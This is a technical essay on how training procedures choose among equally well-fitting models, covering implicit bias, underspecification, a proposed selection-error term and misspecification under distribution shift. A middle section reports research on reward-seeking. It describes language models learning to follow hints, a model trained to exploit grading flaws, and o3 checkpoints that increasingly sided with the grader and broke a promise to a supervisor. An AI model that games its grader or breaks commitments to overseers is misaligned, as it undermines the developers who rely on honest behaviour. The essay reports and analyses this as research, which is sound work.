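Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved the corresponding result for classification in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They study a linear model with labels +1 or −1 and separable data, meaning that some weight vector w classifies every example correctly. As in Wu and colleagues' work on early stopping, the logistic loss then has no minimizer and the weights grow without bound, so only their direction can converge.

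The direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the unit-length w for which the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is as large as possible. This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. After long training, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so w ends up as a combination of those examples alone, which characterizes the maximum-margin solution. Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the limiting direction.

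However, convergence to the limiting direction is very slow. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, but the distance to that direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. A practitioner who stops after a reasonable time has a classifier that hasn't reached the limit, and the theorem doesn't determine which classifier that is.

The results are weaker for deep networks. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2020) covers networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by a positive number c. Networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) without bias terms are an example. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, gradient descent moves its weights towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions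 for a maximum margin, but these conditions do not guarantee a maximum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) gives examples of ReLU networks for which the limit is not even a local maximum of the margin.

Under squared loss, there may be no quantity that plays the role of the norm. Vardi and Shamir (2021) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that even for a single ReLU unit, no explicit function of the weights exactly describes which well-fitting weights gradient descent returns, although an approximate description exists. Park and colleagues say that understanding of practical networks is limited, with some insight into networks so wide that their weights hardly move during training.

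### The case for the architecture

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. If we draw the weights at random, as practitioners do at the start of training, the network computes a given function f with some probability P(f). If we keep drawing until the network fits the training data, we end with a particular fitting function f with probability P(f) divided by the total probability of all fitting functions. The rival account, often called the volume hypothesis, holds that any optimizer returns fitting functions with roughly these probabilities. On this account, functions that generalize well take up most of the weight space that fits the data, and the optimizer is just a faster way to reach that space than repeated random drawing.

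Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws random weights until a network classifies the whole training set correctly. They also tried pattern search, which changes weights and keeps the changes that help, without computing a gradient. On small training sets, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. Guess and check was practical only on small sets. If a random network had a 50% chance of getting each label right, fitting 32 examples with two possible labels would take about four billion guesses.

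Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) avoided that limit in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They trained the same architecture many times from different random starts and counted how often training produced each function. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels on a small test set. They then used a Gaussian process approximation to estimate how often random sampling would produce each function. The two sets of frequencies correlated closely over many orders of magnitude. The optimizer and its settings caused smaller differences.

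The optimizer's preference may also come from noise, which arises because stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a few examples. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) removed this noise by computing every gradient on the full CIFAR-10 training set. With standard settings, the networks did much worse. With longer training, limits on the size of each step and an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient, they matched the usual test accuracy of about 95%. Noise is therefore not necessary for that accuracy, but the experiment does not show that networks can reach it without the preference that theorists attribute to noise, because the penalty imitates that preference.

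An older paper, *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (Fan, Ma and Zhong, 2019), instead describes test accuracy as depending heavily on the optimization algorithm, because large networks usually have many local minima, some of which predict new data better than others. Geiping and colleagues argue that part of that dependence may reflect tuning, since researchers have spent years adjusting settings to suit small batches.

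The linear example shows how both camps can be partly right. If a and b are independent standard normal draws and we keep only the pairs with 2a + 4b = 5, the average pair is (0.5, 1), which is the minimum-norm fit. Individual pairs scatter around it, and their predictions at x = 3 have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Gradient descent from zero returns the minimum-norm fit every time. Random search returns it only on average, with variance in every direction that the data leave open, and a model with more weights has more such directions.

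### Width and depth give different answers

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random sampling with stochastic gradient descent as ways of finding networks with zero error on small training sets, and varied the networks' width and depth. Greater width improved generalization only with gradient descent, so they attribute that benefit to the optimizer. Greater depth hurt generalization about equally with both methods, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

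In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler model, which recovers an unknown matrix as a product of several others. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the factors get wider, and that it is inferior to gradient descent in this case. Guess and check generalized better with more factors, the equivalent of more depth. Peleg and Hein found the opposite for depth, which suggests that its effect varies with the kind of network and task. The two papers' results agree on width. Large modern networks are very wide, so the success of guess and check on small problems is weak evidence that it would succeed on large ones.

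Random search does work at large scale when it starts from pretrained weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes RandOpt, a method that makes random changes to the weights of a pretrained language model, keeps the changes that do well on a task, and combines the predictions of the resulting models. According to the paper, models that do well on a variety of tasks are densely packed around the pretrained weights. But gradient descent found those pretrained weights, so the method does not test whether random search could have found them.

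The optimizer and architecture experiments described here all measure performance on the training distribution P. Two procedures can have the same test accuracy on P and still favour functions that differ on Q. Mingard and colleagues compared functions, not just accuracy, but they did so using the functions' labels on test images from P.

### Starting values, data order and explicit penalties

Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss. In linear regression, this replaces the implicit preference with an explicit one. For any λ above zero, the penalized loss has exactly one minimizer, and gradient descent reaches it from every starting point. As λ shrinks, that minimizer approaches the minimum-norm fit. In the table's second row, even slight weight decay would eventually move the prediction at x = 3 from 6.9 back to about 10.5. In a deep network, the penalized loss has many low points,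 so the result still depends on the starting point.

The seed, as practitioners call it, consists mostly of random starting weights and random data order. Equally accurate networks from different seeds can behave quite differently on new data. Order also matters when a model learns one task after another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 such training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 environments unlike those used in training. They point to salient features of the environments as a driver of the goals agents pursue there.

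### Strategies that earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers now use it heavily on language models after pretraining. Underspecification here means that several strategies earn the same reward.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. Success by either method earns a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. The basic policy-gradient update changes each option's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Once training has raised the success rate to 99%, the model uses A in about 92% of attempts and B in 7%. A variant called the natural policy gradient omits the probability factor, so A and B keep their two-to-one ratio and reach 66% and 33% at the same success rate. The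 options, starting point and rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the algorithm.

The natural-gradient result resembles the Bayesian picture of the volume hypothesis, in which the data only reweight the initial probabilities. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly compares reinforcement learning to updating a prior. The basic update also has what Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls rich-get-richer dynamics, which amplify whatever the model already tended to do. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an extreme case of such narrowing in a language model rewarded for research ideas that worked when run. Late in training, 119 of 128 sampled ideas were one of two simple ones.

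Simplicity may also decide which strategy a model reaches first. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In a small gridworld, regret fell in sudden steps while the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, rose in steps. This coefficient is low when a large volume of nearby weights performs almost equally well, so the result extends the idea behind the volume hypothesis to agents.

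Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how any trait of a model's outputs changes in one training step. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output and let ω be the output's new probability divided by its old one. Then

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two over the model's current outputs. Biologists know this as the selection term of the Price equation. If half of a model's answers are correct, and the trait appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, its average is 40%. A step that raises the share of correct answers evenly from 50% to 60% gives ω = 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The trait rises to 44%, although the reward never mentioned it.

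They tried this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, which was another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The two strategies were not equally good, since doing the arithmetic would have earned more reward. Following the hint was presumably easier for a small model to learn. The formula tracked the change closely, but it needs the model's probabilities after each step, so it cannot by itself forecast the next change.

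*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) aims to identify the pressures behind such changes. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes these pressures quantitatively, to give researchers a common way to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards and doing that. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in one environment out of a hundred is reinforced only by training in that environment, whereas reward-seeking can be reinforced in all of them. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant however rare it was at the start.

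### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by changing what models believe about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using the first style minus the second copy's. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

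They applied the test to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

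To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, a second model with similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to exploit such flaws only weakly. Changes in the gap are more informative than its level, since even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points.

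The o3 result comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in their starting point, tasks and training, so it is unclear which difference matters. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always increase reward-seeking, although it may commonly do so in long and varied runs.

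### Algorithm or class?

In learning theory, the hypothesis class H is only a set of functions. Every row of the table above has the same H, the same data and zero training loss, yet the predictions at x = 3 range from 6.9 to 11.25. So on either account, H alone cannot determine which function training returns.

If the volume hypothesis is right, the choice depends on H and on the probability that the architecture and the distribution of starting weights give each of its members. Changing the optimizer would then do little to fix a bad choice, and developers would have to change the architecture, the starting weights or the data. Training two architectures that can express the same functions could still return different ones, as in the first and last rows of the table. If the optimizer account is right, the choice depends on the algorithm, and a different update rule could fix a bad choice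 without changing the architecture. For width, the evidence favours the optimizer account. Fan and colleagues allow for both influences by letting estimation error depend on the training algorithm as well as on the complexity of the class.

The distinction is harder to draw for a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Its initial probabilities for methods A and B act as the prior, but pretraining produced them with its own optimizer and data.

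## Can the choice among well-fitting models be written as a fourth error term?

Two models with the same risk on P have the same total of approximation, estimation and optimization error, even if they behave very differently on Q. An error term that distinguishes them therefore has to measure risk on Q. Such a term is easy to define, but making its size informative is harder, because the size depends heavily on which other model the trained model is compared with.

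### Underspecification and the near-optimal set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification as a property of a pipeline, which consists of the model class, training data, training procedure and a final accuracy check on held-out examples from P. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk on P. They call this set of predictors F*. Underspecification does harm when members of F* behave differently on other distributions. The pipeline compares predictors only by their performance on P, so even if F* contains one that would do well in deployment, the pipeline may return a different one.

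This definition leaves open how similar the risks must be. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, use a set with an explicit tolerance ε. With R_P for population risk on P, it is

N(ε) = all f in H with R_P(f) ≤ (lowest R_P in H) + ε.

This is the near-optimal set. Unlike F*, it includes every member of H that does well enough on P, even those the pipeline would never return.

### Splitting the excess risk on Q

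The derivation below is assembled from published parts, and none of the papers cited here states the term in this form. Let f be the trained model, and suppose that it lies in N(ε). Then its excess risk on Q, which is R_Q(f) minus the Bayes risk on Q, is the sum of

[lowest R_Q in H − Bayes risk on Q] + [lowest R_Q in N(ε) − lowest R_Q in H] + [R_Q(f) − lowest R_Q in N(ε)].

The first bracket is the approximation error on Q, the extra loss of the best model for Q in the class H compared with the best of all functions. The second, the conflict error, is the extra loss on Q from considering only models that do well on P. It is positive only when doing well on P conflicts with doing as well as possible on Q. The third is the selection error, the gap in loss on Q between the trained model f and the best model for Q in the near-optimal set N(ε). None of the three can be negative, because f belongs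 to N(ε), N(ε) is a subset of H, and H is a subset of the set of all functions.

Hanneke and Kpotufe define the pieces for a different purpose, to find how fast a learner can improve with labelled data from both P and Q. As ε shrinks to zero, the conflict cost approaches what they call the lower pivot. In a finite class, this is the excess risk on Q, relative to the best model in the class, of the minimizer of R_P with the lowest risk on Q. Their upper pivot is the same quantity for the minimizer with the highest risk on Q. The difference between the two pivots is the largest selection error that a learner with unlimited data from P could make.

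The split also matches a distinction that D'Amour and colleagues draw between two kinds of failure. Conflict cost corresponds to structural failure, in which the best predictor on P relies on something that does not hold in deployment. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information from the doctor's examination that the photograph may lack, so the best predictor on P has to use them, and every near-optimal model will lose accuracy when they disappear. Selection error corresponds to underspecified failure, in which the pipeline could have returned a good predictor with no loss of accuracy on P but returned another.

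Developers who know which models to prefer can reduce selection error without losing accuracy on P, but they can reduce conflict cost only by accepting worse performance on P or by changing the data or the model class.

### Two features that agree in training

Suppose that y = x₁, where x₁ has mean zero and unit variance, and that a second feature x₂ equals x₁ in training and −x₁ in deployment. The model class contains all linear predictors w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Substituting for x₂ gives an expected squared error of (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² on the training distribution P and (w₁ − w₂ − 1)² on the deployment distribution Q.

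| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Error on P | Error on Q | Approximation error on Q | Conflict cost | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero error on P. If the second weight is t, the error on Q is 4t², so the selection error in this class has no upper limit. Gradient descent from zero returns the minimum-norm fit, (½, ½), which predicts 0 for every input in deployment.

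No amount of data from P can distinguish these models, because they make the same prediction on every input that P can produce. If we add noise to the training labels, the sum of the two weights has some estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows. But gradient descent from zero still makes the two weights equal, so their contributions still cancel on Q, and the excess risk there is 1 at any sample size.

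Without noise, a single labelled input with x₂ different from x₁ would distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes this idea as the minimal stress test for distinguishing two candidates.

### Where estimation and optimization error go

On P, estimation and optimization error add up to the gap between the trained model's risk and the lowest risk in the class. The model belongs to N(ε) exactly when ε is at least as large as this sum. More data and longer training allow a smaller ε. When Q equals P, the conflict cost is zero and the selection error equals the sum of estimation and optimization error. Selection error therefore replaces these two errors in a split of a different quantity, rather than adding a fourth term to the original three.

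The choice of tolerance affects the result. In the earlier example of lines through the origin, x is 1 or 2 in training and 3 in deployment, and y is x² plus noise. The best slope for Q is 3. One training sample gave a slope of 2.4, which has an excess risk of 3.24 on Q.

| Tolerance ε | Slopes in N(ε) | Conflict cost | Selection error | Excess risk on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
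| 2.5 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 to 3.0 | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Loosening the tolerance ε reclassifies conflict cost as selection error, although the model and its risk stay the same. A value for selection error therefore means little without the tolerance. In the two-feature example, the split is the same for every ε because (1, 0) is optimal on both distributions.

The bound on Q-risk in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) involves the same trade-off. One term is the largest disagreement between any two models whose error on P is at most r. A smaller r reduces this term but may exclude the model that does best on P and Q together, which would increase another term, the joint error.

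We can get four separate terms by introducing f∞, the model that the same procedure would return with unlimited data and training, provided that it would then reach the lowest risk on P. Park and colleagues used a similar ideal network in their analysis of benign overfitting. The excess risk on Q is then the sum of the approximation error on Q, the conflict cost at zero tolerance, the selection error of f∞, and R_Q(f) − R_Q(f∞). The last term is the effect on Q of finite data and incomplete training, and it can be negative. For the slope of 2.4, the four terms are 0, 12.96, 0 and −9.72. The last is negative because noise in the sample happened to move the slope towards the best value for Q. For the two-feature example with noisy labels, the terms are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

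### Is it optimization error?

One objection is that selection error is only optimization error under a new name. The optimizer determines which model training returns, and a different optimizer or starting point can lead to a better one. In the two-feature example, gradient descent started from (½, −½) returns (1, 0).

However, optimization error is zero for all three rows of the two-feature table, whether we measure it in empirical risk, as Jiao and colleagues do, or in population risk on P, as Bottou and Bousquet do. Bottou and Bousquet's comparison of optimizers also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. That assumption fails in the two-feature example because the training loss is flat along the line where the weights add up to 1.

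A theorist could use "optimization" to include tie-breaking between minimizers, as Sterkenburg and colleagues do. Selection error at zero tolerance would then be a kind of optimization error by definition. But more computation or a more precise optimizer can reduce ordinary optimization error, and neither would reduce the error of 1 on Q. The optimizer can cause selection error even when it finds an exact minimizer and so has no optimization error in the ordinary sense.

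### Is it estimation error measured on Q?

A second objection is stronger. Suppose a share p of the training examples has x₂ = −x₁, as in deployment. Then (1, 0) is the only minimizer of R_P, and with enough data the learner will find it. Until then, a model can have a small excess risk on P but a large one on Q. For models in N(ε), the excess risk on Q can be as high as ε/p. If ε = 0.001, this maximum is 0.1 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 0.1%, and 10 when p is 0.01%.

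All of this is ordinary estimation error, magnified by a factor of 1/p. With p = 0.1%, noise of variance 1 and 10,000 training examples, only about ten examples carry information about the difference between the weights. Least squares has an excess risk of about 0.0002 on P and about 0.1 on Q. Both fall in proportion to 1/n.

Much of transfer theory assumes that a relation like this holds. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) assumes that there are numbers C and ρ such that, for every model in the class,

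(excess risk on Q)^ρ ≤ C · (excess risk on P).

If the right-hand side is zero, the left-hand side must be zero too, so the assumption rules out both conflict cost and selection error in the limit of unlimited data. In the example, it holds with ρ = 1 and C = 1/p for any positive p, but no values of C and ρ work when p is zero. Hanneke and Kpotufe later allowed for this case by adding the upper pivot to the bound as a constant that does not shrink with more data from P.

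So the objection holds only when p is above zero. D'Amour and colleagues describe the underspecified case as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for data in which some relevant combinations of circumstances have probability zero. In practice the boundary is less sharp. If p is one in a million and there are 100,000 training examples, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is informative. In theory the resulting error would be estimation error, but the developer would know no more than if p were zero.

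Labelled data from Q would also reduce selection error, by an amount that depends on the model class. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, two features are equal in training and independent in deployment, y is the first feature plus noise, and each model multiplies one of the features by a number c. Models that use the first feature have an excess risk of (1 − c)² on both distributions. Models that use the second have an excess risk of (1 − c)² on P but 1 + c² on Q, so the selection error at c = 1 is 2. (The paper gives the upper pivot as 1, but its formula gives 2.) A few labelled examples from Q are enough to rule out the second feature, and plentiful data from P can then be used to estimate c.

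They prove that combining the two datasets gives no better guarantee than using the better one alone if the loss and the class are both convex. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, as the class of all linear predictors does. In the two-feature example, the error on Q depends only on w₁ − w₂, and data from P contain no information about that difference.

### Redefining the class as what training can reach

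Perhaps H should be replaced by the effective class, the set of models that training can return. If gradient descent from zero returns only models with two equal weights, the effective class contains only those models. They all predict 0 on Q, so the approximation error on Q is 1 and the selection error is zero.

This is consistent, but it only moves the error to another term. It also obscures the fact that the same architecture could represent (1, 0) with no higher training loss. The effective class is also hard to specify, because it changes with the starting weights, the update rule and the data.

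With random starting weights, selection error returns even in the effective class. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights at every step, because the two features are equal in every training example. So w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value d throughout training, and the final error on Q is (d − 1)². If the starting weights are independent standard normal draws, this error averages 3 across seeds, though it is close to zero for some. D'Amour and colleagues already limit their set F* to models a pipeline could return, and they apply it to pipelines that differ only in the seed.

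They also propose telling the two kinds of failure apart by comparing models trained identically except for the random seed, which should have the same defects if the failure is structural. Differences between seeds are good evidence of selection error, but agreement does not rule it out. For example, gradient descent from zero returns (½, ½) every time, and its error of 1 on Q is entirely selection error.

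### When the class contains every answer

The hardest objection to answer is that, for a large class H, the new selection error term can be just another name for the excess risk on Q, which it was meant to help explain. Under covariate shift, the best prediction for each input is the same on P and Q. If H contains the Bayes predictor, that predictor is in N(ε) for every ε and also reaches the Bayes risk on Q. The approximation error on Q and the conflict cost are then both zero, so the selection error equals the whole excess risk on Q.

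For example, among lines through the origin, the best slope on P is 1.8, and at zero tolerance its excess risk of 12.96 on Q is all conflict cost. If we enlarge the class to all functions ax + bx² and training still returns 1.8x, its risk on P is 0.4 above the new minimum, so the tolerance must be at least 0.4 to include it. The near-optimal set then also contains x², which is exactly right on Q, so the whole 12.96 becomes selection error even though the model and its predictions haven't changed.

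A modern network is flexible enough to come close to this case. If P and Q have no inputs in common, a sufficiently rich class contains a function that is right on both, even if the relation between input and output changes. Conflict cost remains only where P and Q share inputs and favour different outputs. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a formula for the largest excess risk on the target distribution, given the excess risk on a training mixture. Even when the mixture excess is zero, the target excess can be positive for two reasons. At some inputs the mixture favours neither label, so a predictor can choose the wrong one without adding to the mixture excess, which leaves room for selection error. At others the mixture favours the label that is wrong for the target, which produces conflict cost. As the allowed mixture excess grows, each further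 unit adds less to the largest target excess, because the worst predictor first makes the mistakes that add the most target excess per unit of mixture excess.

A restricted class can have almost no selection error even under a large shift. In an example from Zhang, Long and colleagues, the correct label changes at x = 0.5, and each model changes its label at a single threshold. Suppose that training inputs are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and deployment inputs between 0 and 1. A threshold with 1% training error is within 0.001 of 0.5, so its deployment error is at most 0.1%. If the class also contains functions that behave like a threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 and arbitrarily elsewhere, the training data don't constrain predictions on 90% of deployment inputs.

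The total error can also be small because the shift is small. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that under a slight covariate shift, models in the Rashomon set (the near-optimal set) remain near-optimal within a slightly looser tolerance. In the two-feature example, if x₂ = −x₁ in only 1% of deployment cases, the error of (½, ½) on Q is 0.01 instead of 1.

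The larger problem is that a learner could match the best member of N(ε) for Q only by luck. Under another deployment distribution, Q′, y equals x₂ and x₁ equals −x₂. The training data would be exactly the same, but now (0, 1) is right and (1, 0) has an error of 4. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) proves a similar, general result about representations, the encoded inputs from which a model predicts. If a representation chosen from training data beats a constant one on some deployment distribution outside the range of the training inputs, there are many others on which it does worse than the constant one. Estimation error is also measured against an ideal model, but more data from P bring the learner closer to that model.

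*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes a case where the ideal exists but is out of reach in this sense. Five policies behaved identically in a training environment with five jobs to complete, but their success rates differed in shifted environments with six to ten jobs. The researchers then built a looser policy that allowed any action that at least one of the five would take. They used model checking, which exhaustively computes what a policy can achieve, to show that it contained a policy with a 100% success rate in every shifted environment. That policy would behave like the five in training, so the failures were selection error, not conflict cost. But finding it required a complete model of the shifted environment.

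### Other reference points

Comparing only models with low population risk on P avoids counting some estimation error as underspecification. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that researchers define the near-optimal set by population risk, by loss on a validation set or by fit to the training set. If a network can interpolate the training data, the set defined by training fit includes models that are wrong almost everywhere between the training examples. Differences among those models are ordinary estimation error, so the set should be defined by population risk, estimated in practice by validation loss. Models in this set can still differ on inputs that P never produces.

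Another option is to compare the trained model with the average fit or a typical fit instead of the best one. Take the two-feature example again, with standard normal starting weights.

| Reference point | Its error on Q | Error of (½, ½) minus reference | Error of (0, 1) minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Average fit, (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Typical (median) fit | about 1.5 | about −0.5 | about 2.5 |

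The average fit is the model whose predictions are the average over all seeds. The bias-variance split divides the average error of 3 across seeds into the average fit's error of 1 and a variance of 2. Developers can build the average fit as an ensemble, and they can measure the variance on unlabelled inputs from Q, because it is only disagreement between models. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) likewise defines underspecification by predictions on unlabelled target data. But developers need labels from Q to measure the average fit's error of 1.

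Comparing with the typical fit shows whether the training procedure does better or worse than a random draw from the models that fit. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) similarly uses the test errors of hypotheses drawn from a chosen distribution to estimate how much inductive bias a task requires. In the example, about 4% of random fits have an error on Q below 0.01, and selecting one of them takes about 4.5 bits of information not contained in P. The typical fit is less sensitive than the best fit to the size of the class, since adding a few unlikely functions barely changes it. But it depends on the distribution of starting weights. If those weights were ten times smaller, the typical fit would have an error of about 1.

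We can also judge a model against the best single choice for a range of plausible deployments. If Q and Q′ are equally likely, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an average error of 2, while the minimum-norm fit, (½, ½), has an average error of 1, the lowest possible. It therefore has no selection error by this standard, although its error on Q is 1 higher than that of the best fit for Q. Someone still has to decide which deployments are plausible. Zhao warns that too broad a family of deployments includes arbitrary labels and makes the task impossible, while too narrow a family may leave out the shift that matters.

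## How does a model class that lacks the truth fail when the data change?

Even when exactly one model in a class fits the training distribution P best, the trained model can fail in deployment, but underspecification cannot be the cause. The class may be misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the truth, or the same inputs may have different right answers under P and the deployment distribution Q.

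### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose y = x² without noise, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the class contains all straight lines. With unlimited data, least squares returns x − 1/6, the unique best line. Its mean squared error is 1/180, and its predictions are never off by more than 1/6 on the training range. Now suppose x is always 3 in deployment. The line predicts about 2.83, but the right answer is 9, so the squared error is about 38.

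Lines that fit almost as well fail in the same way. Every line with a training error within 0.001 of the minimum predicts between 2.5 and 3.2 at x = 3, so the members of an ensemble of such lines would agree closely and all be wrong by about 6. Some lines predict the correct value there, but the lowest training error among them is about 0.51, some 90 times the minimum. At zero tolerance, the whole 38 is therefore conflict cost in the split derived earlier. The conflict exists only because the model class is limited to straight lines, since x² is right on both distributions.

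Widening the class to all continuous functions eliminates the approximation error. But infinitely many of these functions equal x² between 0 and 1, they can take any value at x = 3, and the training data contain no information about which is right. If training returns a function that follows x² up to x = 1 and then a straight line to 2.83 at x = 3, the squared error there is still 38, but all of it is now selection error. The prediction is the same as before, but the remedy is different. With lines, the class has to change because no rule for choosing among good fits would help, whereas with continuous functions, a preference for low-degree polynomials would fix the prediction without increasing the error on P.

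### Misspecification amplification

Misspecification causes limited error on Q if P covers the inputs that occur on Q. The density ratio at an input is its density under Q divided by its density under P. If C is the largest density ratio and the best prediction for each input stays the same, a model's mean squared error on Q is at most C times its error on P. For deployment inputs uniform between 0.9 and 1, C is 10, so the error of the line x − 1/6 is at most 0.056. Its actual error is 0.015. For deployment inputs at x = 3, the density ratio is infinite, so this bound gives no limit on the error.

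Least squares can incur the factor of C even when the class contains a model that is nearly right everywhere. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) proved that when some model in the class is within ε of the best prediction at every input, the error of least squares on Q can still come arbitrarily close to Cε², even with infinite data. They call this misspecification amplification.

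Their proof needs only two models. Let y be 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, so that the best prediction is always 0.5. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and deployment uses only the lowest 1% of them, so C is 100. With ε = 0.05, the models could be:

| Model | Prediction on the lowest 1% of inputs | Prediction elsewhere | Error on P | Error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
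| Bad | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0024 | 0.2401 |

Least squares selects the bad model because that model is perfect on 99% of the training inputs, which slightly outweighs its large errors on the rest. Its error on Q is 96 times the good model's. Strictly, the failure comes from misspecification, because P has a unique best model. But the two models' errors on P differ by only about 0.0001, so at any tolerance above that, both are near-optimal and the loss on Q counts as selection error. Distinguishing this difference from label noise would take roughly half a million examples. With far fewer, chance largely determines which model least squares returns.

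Amortila and colleagues avoid amplification with a method they call disagreement-based regression. It compares each candidate with every rival, but only on training inputs where their predictions differ by at least 3ε, so small gains in accuracy elsewhere can't offset large errors in one place. It then returns the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. In the example, 3ε is 0.15. The models differ by 0.05 on most inputs and by 0.44 on the lowest 1%, so the method compares them only on the lowest 1%, where the good model is much more accurate.

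The method guarantees an error on Q of at most 17ε², plus a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow. The density ratio still multiplies the sampling term, but no longer the misspecification term. The learner needs no information about Q. Simpler fixes reduce the error less. For example, an average of the two models still predicts 0.77 on the lowest 1% of inputs, an error of 0.073. However, the guarantee improves on Cε² only when C is above 17, and the method seems computationally intractable for large classes. Amortila and colleagues developed it partly for reinforcement learning, and they leave open how common amplification is in practice.

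Language models can cause a similar shift themselves. They learn to predict the next token, roughly a word, in text that people wrote, but in use they continue text of their own. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured the distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one. If the class contains the truth, their bound on this distance does not depend on the length H of the text. If the best model in the class is at a squared distance of ε² from the truth, next-token training can return one at a squared distance of order ε²H. A learner can avoid this growth in principle, but they proved that any training loss that adds up errors token by token can lead to it. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for one simple class no efficient algorithm can do much better.

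### When the class contains the truth

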